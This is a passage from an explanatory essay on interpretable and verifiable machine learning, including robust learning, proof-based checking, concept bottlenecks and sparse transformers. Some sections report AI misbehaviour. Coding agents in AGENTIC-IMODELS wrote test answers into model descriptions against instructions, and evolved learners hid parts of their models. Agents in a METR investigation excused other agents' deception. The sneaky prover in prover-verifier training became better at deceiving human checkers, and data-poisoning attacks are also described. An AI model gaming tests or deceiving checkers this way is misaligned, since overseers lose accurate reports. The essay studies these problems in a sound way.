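
I think Yang and colleagues are probably right about clear photographs, but their argument doesn't apply to loans. Two borrowers with identical data can have different outcomes, so the classes aren't separated. If the bank's model gets its accuracy by combining many weak signals, making it robust may reduce that accuracy.

### When some of the training data is bad

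An attacker or a careless clerk can also corrupt the training data itself, and even a little corruption may greatly distort the result. If 999 borrowers earn $50,000 on average and someone enters the thousandth income as $1 billion, the mean jumps to about $1.05 million. A larger false entry would raise the mean further, without limit.

The median solves this for one column, but small errors add up over many columns. If 5% of the rows are false and all push in the same direction, the median of a bell-shaped column moves by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Over 10,000 independent columns, these shifts combine into a straight-line distance of nearly 7 standard deviations.

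Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2018), in *Resilience*, identified a property of good data that prevents this. A set of points is *resilient* if deleting any small share of them barely moves the mean. Suppose 95 of 100 rows are good and resilient, but the bank doesn't know which. It looks for any resilient set of 95 rows, which must share at least 90 rows with the good set. Deleting at most five rows from either set leaves only the shared rows, so both sets have means close to the mean of the shared rows, and therefore close to each other.

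If incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, deleting five of 95 rows moves the mean by at most about $4,700. So the bank's estimate is within about $9,400 of the mean of the good rows, however extreme the false ones are.

Searching for a resilient set can take too long, so practical methods filter the data instead. False rows can't move the mean far without also increasing the variance. To move the mean by one standard deviation, 5% of the rows would have to lie about 20 standard deviations away, which would make the variance in that direction about 20 times as large. The filter therefore finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is too large for good data, it removes the most extreme rows and repeats.

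*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies such a filter during training, to the change each example would make to the model. On a spam dataset with 1% false examples, its test error was 7.4%, while other defences had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. The error with clean data was 3%.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, computed approximate upper bounds on the harm that such *data poisoning* can do to learners that remove outliers and then train as usual. Some image datasets were resistant, but on film reviews an attack that added 3% false data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The same three researchers later designed stronger attacks that evaded a range of common outlier filters and raised the error on film reviews to 29%.

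Levine and Feizi (2021) gave a simpler certificate in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The bank could divide its 10,000 loans into 50 separate groups, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Each false loan can then affect only one model. If the models vote 40 to 10 that an applicant will repay, an attacker would need to add at least 15 false loans to reach a tie. The drawback is that each model is trained on only 200 loans. On CIFAR-10, where each model is also trained on few images, the method could certify half of the test images against only nine added training images.

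All of these promises hold only if the amount of bad data stays below some limit. If a lender's records from a whole region are wrong, they may look like the records of a genuine group of borrowers, and no filter can identify which records to trust. A clean training set also doesn't help when later applicants differ from the earlier ones.

### Estimating error without outcomes

If a recession changes the applicants, the bank may have to wait years to learn how many of its predictions were wrong. The method of Steinhardt and Liang from the introduction can sometimes estimate the error right away, if three groups of columns are independent of one another among applicants with the same outcome.

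In a simple version, the bank has one small model for each group of columns. Each model is wrong equally often for defaulters and repayers. On the new applicants, models 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, models 1 and 3 agree 66%, and models 2 and 3 agree 62%. For each pair, let m be the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, so m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.32 and m₂₃ = 0.24. If b is a model's share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, independence means that m₁₂ = b₁ × b₂, and likewise for the other pairs. Therefore

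b₁² = (m₁₂ × m₁₃) / m₂₃ = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So b₁ is 0.8, and model 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3.

The full method also uses how often all three models agree, so it allows their errors to differ between classes. It handles more than two classes and can estimate losses that depend on a model's confidence. In a test on handwritten digits, Steinhardt and Liang trained a classifier on normal images, then dimmed the new images more and more towards the edges. Their estimates followed the true loss closely. But they had built each image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so that the independence condition would hold.

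They presented the result as an answer to Bottou's challenge, but the independence condition is hard to meet. A borrower who loses a job may fall behind on payments and take on debt at the same time, so those columns are correlated even among people who default. Suppose this link leads models 1 and 2 to make more of the same mistakes, so that they agree 84% of the time instead of 74%, while each is as accurate as before. The formula then puts model 1's accuracy at about 98% when it is really 90%, and the bank would trust the model too much.

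The equation has another solution, b₁ = −0.8, in which all three models are usually wrong. If the meanings of "default" and "repay" were swapped, the applicants' data would look the same. The bank therefore has to assume that its models are still right more than half the time, or check a few real outcomes.

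## Can an opaque system produce results that people can check?

A bank can check a set of rules without understanding how someone found them. Suppose a consultant gives the bank a list of three rules and refuses to explain where it came from. The bank can read the list and count its errors on 1,000 old loans that the consultant never saw. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on those loans will be within 4.3 percentage points of the true error rate with 95% probability, however the consultant worked, as long as new applicants resemble the old ones.

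An opaque system, such as a large neural network, might write a list of rules, a proof or a worked solution, and people would then check that output instead of the network. This avoids the loss of accuracy only if checking an output is much easier than finding it, and if an output small enough to check can also be accurate. Mathematical proofs often meet both conditions. Short lending rules are easy to check, but they can be only as accurate as the best short rules, however capable the system that writes them.

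### Rules written by a language model

In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) had a language model write small classifiers one rule at a time. Their program, CLIPPER, keeps the outer loop of SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999, but prompts the language model for each rule instead of using SLIPPER's greedy search.

In an example set of 1,000 loans, 200 ended in default. CLIPPER starts with a base score of ½ ln(0.2/0.8), or −0.69, where a negative total means "repay". It then weights the loans so that defaulted and repaid loans each make up half of the total weight. Next it draws 100 loans, favouring those with more weight, and sends them to the language model with the column names. The language model returns a few lines of Python that encode one rule, such as "three or more late payments in the past year".

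CLIPPER runs this rule on all 1,000 loans. Let p be the total weight of the defaulters that the rule covers and q the total weight of the repayers it covers. The rule's own weight is

α = ½ ln[ (p + ε) / (q + ε) ]

where ε is 1/(2n) for n loans, which prevents division by zero. If the rule covers 80 defaulters and 40 repayers, p is 0.2, q is 0.025 and α is 1.03. An applicant whom the rule covers now scores −0.69 + 1.03 = 0.34, so the prediction is "default". CLIPPER keeps a rule only if √p − √q is large enough, and otherwise adjusts the base score.

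It then divides the weight of the 80 defaulters by 2.8 and multiplies the weight of the 40 repayers by 2.8. The next sample will therefore contain more of the loans that the rules so far get wrong. After the last round, the classifier is a list of rules with weights, much like the points card described earlier, and it makes predictions without calling a language model.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no versions of tables from the benchmark of Kruschel and colleagues. These are the average errors on seven of them with 1,200 training rows:

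| Learner | Error |
| --- | --- |
| SLIPPER, seeing 100 rows per round | 23.4% |
| CLIPPER, seeing 100 rows per round | 22.5% |
| SLIPPER, seeing all rows | 22.0% |
| CLIPPER with hints | 21.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the top two rows, where both learners had the same information and the language model wrote better rules. But a search can easily use every row of data, while longer samples didn't help the language model. The hints in the last row partly fix this by listing the best single condition for each column, which SLIPPER's search found using the full data. With 2,000 rows of data, SLIPPER was again ahead, even when CLIPPER had hints. A bank with 10,000 loans might therefore gain nothing from using the language model.

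CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on text. On five collections of reviews and possible spam, its average error with 750 training texts was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best of the other readable learners. Part of the gain came from using the raw text, since SLIPPER used only the set of words in each text. When CLIPPER used the same word sets, its error was 16.4%.

These well-known datasets may have been in the language model's training data. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after that data ended. On these abstracts, CLIPPER's error was 6.9%, against 8.4% for SLIPPER. When CLIPPER had to use word sets, its error was 9.0%.

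To find out how much the language model relied on background knowledge, the researchers replaced every name in the tables with a meaningless code, so "late payments" might become "V17". With 250 training rows, CLIPPER's average error on eight tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, higher than SLIPPER's 23.1% with all rows. So the language model's advantage on small tables came largely from knowing what the columns mean. A loan officer has the same kind of knowledge and could use it to judge whether each rule makes sense.

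The median number of rules was between 4.5 and 13.5, depending on the setting, but one rule can contain several conditions. Asking for the whole classifier at once worked less well, with an error of 24.8% at 1,200 rows. The choice of language model mattered little, and a small one cost about four cents per run. Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER only with other readable or fairly small models, so the study doesn't show how far it is behind boosted trees or pretrained networks.

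They also mention a hacking incident involving AI agents that was investigated by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The researchers worked with agents to write simple text patterns for sorting messages, although the agents could have sorted the messages directly. The same investigation had found that agents tend to describe other agents' deception too charitably. A person can read a text pattern and see what it does, even if an agent wrote it.

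### Learners that print one model and use another

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the broader task of inventing whole learners. An agent edits a file that defines a learner, and a program scores the learner in two ways. It fits the learner to 65 tables and ranks its accuracy. It also fits the learner to artificial data, prints a description of the resulting model, and gives GPT-4o only that description, with questions such as what the model predicts for a certain input. The agent receives both scores, changes the file and tries again, typically 50 to 200 times.

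The agents worked with 43 of these reading tests, and the researchers kept another 157 back. In the table below, an accuracy rank of 0 is best and 1 is worst:

| Model | Accuracy rank | Held-out reading tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN-2.5 (pretrained network) | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (evolved) | 0.19 | 71% |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit (evolved) | 0.48 | 76% |
| Ordinary weighted sum | between 0.60 and 0.82 | 69% |

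HingeEBM seems nearly as accurate as TabPFN, but the short, readable equation it prints only approximates part of the model. HingeEBM first fits a sum of bent lines and prints a simplified, straight-line version of that sum. It then fits an explainable boosting machine to the remaining errors and adds that machine's output to every prediction, without printing it.

Singh and colleagues give an example in which the outcome rises by 1.5 for each unit of one column above zero, but by only 0.3 per unit below zero. HingeEBM prints a single slope of 1.54. If that column is −2 and the others are zero, the printed equation gives about −3.2, while the right answer is −0.6. Rudin found the same fault in explanations of black boxes, and here the explanation is headed "Ridge Regression", the name of a standard weighted sum.

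The researchers highlight ten evolved models, and at least four of the five most accurate ones predict with parts that their descriptions leave out. One of them uses a blend of black boxes to predict many rows at once, but a short equation to predict a single row. The scoring made such designs likely because it measured accuracy on real tables and readability on separate artificial ones. SparseSignedBasisPursuit is a better example of what the search achieved, because its description mentions no hidden part. It is more accurate than an ordinary weighted sum and slightly easier for GPT-4o to read, but much less accurate than TabPFN.

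Some agents also cheated more openly by writing answers to the 43 known tests into the descriptions, although their instructions forbade it. The held-out tests exposed this. The readers in all the tests were language models, not people, and HingeEBM's score fell to 50% when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o as the reader, partly because GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer when the description lacked the information.

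Four agents analysed data better when they had access to the evolved learners, scoring 8% to 73% higher on a benchmark in which GPT-4o compared their work with analyses by human experts. But a bank that wants to rely on a printed equation should run it on held-out loans and compare the results with the model's predictions. For HingeEBM, this check would show that the equation leaves out part of the model.

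A black box can also help without supplying any part of the final predictor. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN only to choose which columns should share a term in a generalized additive model. Its method, TabDistill, fits TabPFN to the table and finds which groups of up to three columns jointly affect TabPFN's predictions. It then passes the groups that matter in the most rows to an explainable boosting machine, which learns the terms from the data as usual.

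Unlike FAST, TabDistill can therefore choose terms with three columns. Jia and colleagues ranked nine ways of choosing terms on 79 small tables. TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 on tables with numeric outcomes and 3.1 on the others, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. These ranks don't show how much TabDistill reduces error. A term with three columns is also hard to draw on one graph, but people can still inspect everything the final model uses.

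### Checking a model that someone else trained

Suppose the bank buys a model from a company that says it trained the model on far more loans than the bank owns. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) introduces the problem with a similar buyer and seller. Cryptography could prove that the company ran the promised training program, but that wouldn't help if the company's data were poor.

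Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask whether the buyer can check the model with much less data than it would need to train one. In their definition of *PAC verification*, the buyer exchanges messages with the seller and then either accepts a model or rejects. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

- *Completeness*: if the seller is honest, the buyer accepts a model whose error is at most ε above the lowest in the class.
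- *Soundness*: whatever a dishonest seller does, even with unlimited computing power, the buyer doesn't accept a model worse than that.

If the buyer knows that some model in the class is perfect, it can check the seller's model by measuring that model's error on about 1/ε² rows, however large the class is. Noise makes the check harder. A model that gets 16% of loans wrong may be close to the best possible or very poor, and the buyer can't tell which from that model's error alone.

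The seller therefore has to prove that every other model in the class also makes many errors. For example, the class might be cutoffs on debt as a share of income, with the seller's cutoff at 40%. This cutoff misclassifies defaulters below it and repayers above it, and each group makes up 8% of all applicants. Any lower cutoff still gets all of those repayers wrong, and any higher cutoff still gets all of those defaulters wrong. Every cutoff therefore has an error of at least 8%, so the seller's error of 16% is at most twice the lowest possible. The bank only has to confirm the two shares on a modest sample. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a proof a *certificate of loss*.

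Now suppose there are d kinds of borrower, each with a separate cutoff. The seller sends d certificates, and the bank needs only about √d rows to check them, because it tests whether the errors as a whole are spread as the seller stated. Learning the cutoffs takes about d rows. With d = 10,000, checking takes roughly 100 rows and learning takes 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Cutoffs that pass the check may still have up to twice the lowest error, plus ε. That may not be good enough for a bank, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that learning to this looser standard would also take nearly d rows.

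The saving can't be much larger. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) proves that checking takes at least about √d rows for classes with VC dimension d. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class where checking a model takes about as many rows as learning it.

A buyer may also have only random rows of data, which are easier to collect, while the seller can choose inputs and learn their outputs. For a broad class of functions that includes small decision trees, researchers believe that no fast learner can succeed from random rows alone, but a fast learner that chooses its inputs can. Goldwasser and colleagues let the buyer send chosen inputs to the seller and use the answers. The buyer catches a lying seller by arranging its questions so that it already knows some of the answers, and the seller can't tell which. The method assumes that every combination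 of inputs is equally common, which isn't true of borrowers. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops general tools for such protocols and applies them to more classes of yes-or-no functions.

These protocols require the seller to answer each buyer's questions, and few companies would want to do that for every customer. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces this exchange with a certificate that the seller publishes once. The method covers learners in the statistical query model, which use only averages of the data. The certificate lists the answers to all k of the learner's queries. A bank estimates the same averages from its own loans and accepts the certificate if they all match closely enough.

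The bank needs far fewer rows than the seller. A learner that chooses each question after seeing the last answer can overfit, and preventing this requires a number of rows that grows with √k, where k is the number of questions. The bank gets all the questions at once, so the number of rows it needs grows only with log k. For 10,000 questions, the seller needs about 11 times as many rows as the bank, ignoring constants.

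The check also handles one form of distribution shift, in which the seller trained the model on people very different from the bank's applicants. If the certificate passes on the bank's own applicants, the guarantee holds for them. If the applicants differ in a way that affects the answers, the check fails and the bank knows not to rely on the model. The bank would need to run a new check if a recession came later.

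This saves data but not computing, because the bank has to rerun the learner's steps using the published answers. Ngo and Kim also show that, for some tasks, every method of this general kind needs a number of questions that grows exponentially with √d. Nobody has produced such a certificate for a large network. Training one involves an average for each weight at every step, so the certificate for a network with 53 million weights would be enormous.

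### Answers that come with a proof

PAC verification concerns a model's average error, so it can't show whether a particular answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models that prove each answer separately. Suppose a model states that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It can provide the numbers −3 and 7 as a proof. Because −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21, every common divisor of 1,071 and 462 also divides 21. Since 21 itself divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor. Anyone can check this with a calculator, even if a huge network produced the answer.

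A person writes a checking program, called the verifier. It must be designed so that no system, however powerful, can make it accept a wrong answer with a probability above some small s. A model is *β-self-proving* if, for a share β of typical questions, it gives an answer and gets the verifier to accept it. At least a share β − s of its answers must then be right. With β = 0.9 and s = 0.01, at least 89% are right.

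The verifier rejects nearly all wrong answers, so the user knows not to rely on them, and the model in effect abstains. The limit on wrong acceptances holds for every question, including questions unlike any in the training data, which makes it stronger than most of the guarantees in earlier sections. Distribution shift can make the model fail to prove its answers more often, but it can't weaken the verifier.

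Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model, which they tested on a simple arithmetic task. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates examples of successful proofs. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, it generates its own attempts, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. They describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which has since become a common way to train language models, as an implementation of the second method. But trainers often compute these rewards by comparing the model's final answer with one they already know. A model trained this way may answer well without giving the user anything to check.

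People can also prove that part of a network works after training it. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports on small blocks that learned to follow chains of statements about families for three language models. Each of the 23 blocks that learned the task has a proof that it works for inputs of every size, within stated conditions, and the proof checker Lean confirmed nine of these proofs. Another block answered all 3,000 random tests correctly when it ran for as long as it needed, but the proof method rejected it because it was too slow to finish in the steps allowed and gave wrong answers for chains of four or more statements. The proofs start from the block's inputs, so people still have to measure how well the language model turns text into those inputs.

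### What a proof checker leaves to people

Formal mathematics is the clearest success of this approach. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether a person or a network wrote it. AlphaProof, an early example from Google DeepMind, wrote Lean proofs for three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians can rely on these proofs without knowing how the system found them.

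Someone still has to read the statement that Lean checked. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean's formal language by hand, and a reader must confirm that each translation means the same as the original. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but no proof checker can do it, because the intended meaning exists only in people's heads and in informal text.

People can easily write the wrong statement to prove. Suppose a programmer asks a network for a sorting program with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this requirement, and Lean would accept the proof. The statement must also require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. Proof checking therefore helps most where people can state precisely what they want.

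Replacing the formal checker with another language model weakens the guarantee. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had language models judge whether proofs were correct, then checked their verdicts against those of a formal system. OpenAI's o3 gave the right verdict on 81% of its own proofs and 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own verdicts were right 89% to 91% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but a high score on a test set doesn't limit how often an adversarial system could fool the judge.

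### Solutions trained to be legible

Most explanations and worked solutions are in ordinary language, which has no exact checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to train a language model to write solutions that people can check, using school mathematics problems with known answers. Training a model only to get the right answer made it accurate, but its solutions became hard for people to follow.

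Their remedy uses a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do. The next round's verifier trains on both kinds of solution, which should make it harder to fool.

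Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifiers resisted attacks better. People with limited time also judged the helpful solutions correctly more often, although the training had used only a small model as the reader. But they became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. The training therefore also made the model better at deceiving people, so anyone who uses the method has to be sure which role the model is playing.

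The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. It can be worth paying if people use only the solutions that they accept. Take two invented models:

| | Trained for right answers | Trained for legibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions that are right | 90% | 85% |
| Right solutions that readers accept | 90% | 95% |
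| Wrong solutions that readers accept | 20% | 8% |
| Accepted solutions that are wrong | 2.4% | 1.5% |

Readers accept 83% of the first model's solutions and 82% of the second's. The second model is less accurate, but readers who rely on the solutions they accept make fewer mistakes with it. This result depends entirely on how well readers check the solutions, so anyone deciding whether the benefit justifies the lower accuracy has to measure both acceptance rates.

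Kirchner and colleagues studied school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family, and they needed problems with known answers to train both models. It is still unclear whether the effect holds for problems that no person can solve. Later work has mostly extended the theory. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also trains the verifier instead of writing it by hand. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes interactive proofs for AI safety in which a weak verifier checks a more powerful prover, and an honest prover needs only a practical amount of computing.

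*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most work on verifying model outputs either uses the verifier only for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. But people do make mistakes when they read long solutions, and the apartment experiments suggest that these mistakes can be large even when everything the reader needs is on the screen.

### Where accuracy still suffers

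When a verifier accepts only right answers, checking doesn't reduce accuracy on the answers that pass. It can reduce coverage, because a model may find the right answer but fail to prove it. By contrast, a readable model has to make the predictions itself, so its form limits its accuracy. Improving the system that produces it can lead to a better list of rules, but not one better than the best list in the allowed class. For example, in a comparison of six models on tables with numeric outcomes, TabDistill's output, an explainable boosting machine with terms chosen by TabPFN, had an average rank of 2.3. That was ahead of boosted trees at 3.3 but behind TabPFN itself at 1.6.

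Letting the system write its results in a richer language can reduce the loss of accuracy. A correct decision tree for the parity of ten bits needs at least 1,024 leaves, but a language model can write one line of Python that counts the ones and tests whether the count is odd. Kumar and colleagues found a smaller gain when they used CLIPPER to extract values such as age and blood sodium from patients' notes. Rules that could use any Python code found 91.4% of the values, compared with 86.0% for text patterns, and were about equally precise. But if the code grows long enough, it becomes opaque too.

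Many predictions also have no proof of any length. When a bank decides on a loan, the applicant has not yet repaid or defaulted, so no verifier can confirm the prediction. The bank can check only the model's average error or the reasons given for its prediction. A person can easily check a single answer about a photograph by looking at it, but checking every answer this way would save no work, because looking at the photograph is the whole task.

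## Can a large neural network itself be built to be readable?

So far, researchers can make one layer of a large network readable, but this lowers accuracy by an amount that is hard to determine. They can also trace every step behind a few simple behaviours of a small network, but this takes an enormous amount of computing.

Small models do badly on photographs because a single pixel means little on its own. Text has a milder form of the same problem. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the token "late" means different things in "late payment" and "her late husband".

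Neural networks get around this by computing in layers. Early layers of an image network combine pixels into edges and textures, and later ones combine those into quantities that respond to things like wings. But each quantity usually responds to several unrelated things. The designs below try to make some of the quantities respond to one thing each during training, instead of explaining the finished network afterwards.

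Even if people can name a network's parts, they may not be able to predict its behaviour. A quantity called "beak" may respond to the whole bird, or the network may hardly use it. Researchers have to test the names by using them to predict the effect of a change, then making the change and checking the result.

### Predictions from named concepts

As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, recount, Koh and colleagues introduced the *concept bottleneck* in 2020. It splits a network into two stages:

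c = φ(x), then y = ψ(c)

The first stage, φ, turns the input x into scores for a list of concepts that people chose. The second, ψ, predicts the outcome y from those scores alone, often with a weighted sum. Each training example needs labels for the concepts as well as the outcome.

Suppose a network has to tell northern cardinals from summer tanagers, which are both red. In this invented example, the second stage computes

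3 × crest + 2 × black face − 2.5

and predicts a cardinal if the result is above zero. In one photo a leaf covers part of the crest, so the first stage gives 0.2 for the crest and 0.6 for the black face. The result is −0.7, and the network predicts a tanager. A birdwatcher who can see the crest sets that score to 1, which raises the result to 1.7 and corrects the prediction. The first stage is still a black box, but anyone can check its scores by looking at the photo.

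This works only if the scores mean what their names suggest. If both stages are trained together, the first can use the exact values of the scores to pass on information that their names don't cover. Suppose most of the cardinals in the training photos were sitting in snow. The network might then learn to give a crest 0.95 in snow and 0.85 elsewhere, and the second stage could use the difference. This is called *concept leakage*. A birdwatcher who sets the crest score to 1 would then unknowingly signal snow to the second stage as well.

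Koh and colleagues prevented this by training the second stage on the true concept values, which are 0 or 1 and so have no decimals for it to use. But then two species that match on every listed concept always get the same prediction. A short list of concepts therefore tends to reduce accuracy, while a long one takes a lot of work to write and label.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, note that concept bottlenecks needed people to specify the concepts and often did worse than black boxes. They had GPT-3 write sentences about each category and used another network, CLIP, to score how well each sentence fits an image. They report accuracy similar to that of black boxes. But the score for a sentence about a bird's crest is only as reliable as CLIP's ability to recognise crests.

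### Comparing parts of a picture with learned examples

Other image networks work without named concepts by dividing a picture into regions, comparing each region with *prototypes* learned from the training images, and adding up the similarities. The explanation for a prediction might be that a wing in the picture looks like a prototype wing.

Many of these networks are now *vision transformers*, which cut an image into small patches. In a step called *attention*, the network updates the numbers stored for each patch using information from the others. After a few such steps, the numbers for the wing also contain information about the head and the background, so the similarity attributed to the wing may come from elsewhere in the image.

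In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much this matters by making five existing part-based and prototype networks process each image region without the rest of the image. On a standard set of photos of 200 bird species, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points for two networks, by 40 and 48 for two others, and by 82 for the last, which left it close to chance. In another test, they painted over a part with a flat colour. The existing networks still assigned the missing part 75% to 95% of its original evidence.

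Their own network processes six parts separately. Two parts can exchange information only through an extra term explicitly assigned to that pair, so a prediction is an exact sum of at most six part terms and 15 pair terms. They also removed parts to test whether these terms predict how the output changes. The terms' ranking of the effects closely matched the actual ranking, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other networks.

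Across 11 sets of images, this network was more accurate on average than the leaky ones. Some of that advantage may come from its size, since the main version builds on a pretrained network with about 1.1 billion parameters. The comparison also doesn't measure how much accuracy the network loses relative to an unrestricted one. The design needs more computation as the parts get finer, because 12 parts would form 66 pairs. People can read the sum, but not the calculation that turns a wing's pixels into a similarity score.

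### Keeping nearly every weight at zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models with few connections to make the calculation itself readable (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero after every training step, and gradually reduced the number they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then connects to few others, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

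The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model had to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could reach a loss of 0.15 while everything else stayed frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

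The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention step then copies that record to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues used a circuit for nested lists to predict when the full model would make mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, and it chooses by averaging the number of open brackets over all the text so far. If the cutoff were 0.15, for example, two open brackets among ten tokens (0.2) would count as a nested list, but two among 40 tokens (0.05) would not. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists. They also expected stray brackets in an earlier comment to make it treat a flat list as nested. Both predictions were right, and ordinary models of similar ability also failed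 on long nested lists.

This is the strongest evidence in this section that reading a network's parts can help people foresee its mistakes. But the researchers examined only three circuits this closely. They picked ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. They only partly understood the third, which tracks the type of a variable. Freezing the other parts at their averages is also a lenient test. The circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, in which those parts can take any value they normally have.

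Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, checked single weights instead of circuits chosen for a task. They set one weight to zero, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those passages. On new text, they restored the weight only where the program predicted it would matter. The program passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

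| Model | Nonzero weights with a description that held up |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Another sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same design, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable short description. The table counts a description only if it held up reliably across ten samples of new text. On a single new sample, descriptions held up for 35% of the weights in OpenAI's model, compared with 5% in Pythia-70m.

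Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form such blocks. Better software could reduce the difference, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

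With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a wider model predicts better and has smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between the two at each layer. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed what the ordinary model wrote. This approach could avoid the need to replace the ordinary model, but they tested it on only two simple behaviours.

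Sparse networks may lose less accuracy on tabular data. *Escaping the forest* (Raieli, Jeanray and Gerart, 2026) reports that a sparse network for biomedical data matches or beats boosted trees and trains without a graphics chip.

### Language models built around concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied concept bottlenecks to language models that classify text and to others that generate it. They report that the classifiers are competitive with black boxes.

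The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. All the results below come from Guide Labs, including those in the paper by Madsen and colleagues, who work there.

Just before Steerling predicts a token, its internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model splits this list into three parts:

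state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model uses about 33,700 named concepts, such as a topic or a tone of writing, and about 101,000 unnamed ones that it learned on its own. It scales each concept's list of numbers by how strongly the concept applies, then adds the lists together. The final step is a weighted sum, so the score of every possible token splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and a remainder that the concepts don't account for.

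The three parts would add up exactly even if the concepts were useless, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out. The split's usefulness depends on how much the concepts contribute and whether their names fit.

Named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the contributions in the base model, but nobody can read the unnamed ones without first working out what they stand for. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the remainder from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But in earlier trials with a smaller model, training without it reduced ability so much that Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder.

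A language model wrote the concept names. To check them, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most typical of the texts labelled with each concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5, and that of names written by other people 3.50. The comparison supports the names as labels for the training texts, but it doesn't test what the network does with the concepts.

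Editing the concepts does test that. If a concept's numbers mean what its name suggests, adding them to the model's state should make it write about that concept. After the main phase of training, about a third of the concepts tested never switched on, however strong the edit. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
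| Editing the concept | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Editing after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Editing the concept inside the model brought it out more strongly than asking for it did, but produced much worse text. Having a named concept in the model was not enough to make its effect reliable, so Guide Labs had to include exercises in responding to such edits in the further training.

These are average benchmark scores for Steerling and some ordinary models of similar size, in percent. The two columns use different sets of tests:

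| Model | Base model | After training to follow instructions |
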